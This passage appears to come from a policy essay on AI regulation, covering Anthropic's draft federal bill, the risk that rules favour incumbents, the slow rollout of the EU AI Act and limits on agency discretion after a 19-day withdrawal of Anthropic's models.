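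Companies that ask for regulation can also weaken it. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act as it then stood, and thought it arguably made it legally harder than before to block a dangerous release. Anthropic may have wanted a bill that could pass a divided Congress. But Amodei had publicly called for legal requirements a month earlier, and a reader of his essays would have expected a tougher draft.

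Rules can also benefit large companies by keeping small ones out. ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) warns that even voluntary reviews could favour incumbents. The revenue thresholds in California and New York reduce this danger by exempting smaller developers from the heaviest duties, but they do not address lobbying. The best remedy for lobbying is probably to have several regulators, since a company would then have to persuade officials in Sacramento, Albany and Brussels as well as Washington.

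Delay is harder to fix. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to rewrite it to cover general-purpose models. Regulators could not fine the developers of those models until more than five years after the proposal. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. OpenAI had no model that it rated Critical in June 2025, 18 months before December 2026.

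Legislators can save time by leaving the details to an agency that can update them, but this gives the agency more of the discretion that officials used secretively in June. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought that the June order had created the framework for a workable system and failed only by leaving it voluntary. A compulsory version would still need limits on the officials who ran it, such as a deadline for explaining an emergency order. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models lasted 19 days, so a one-week deadline would have forced the government to publish its reasons while the models were still off the market.
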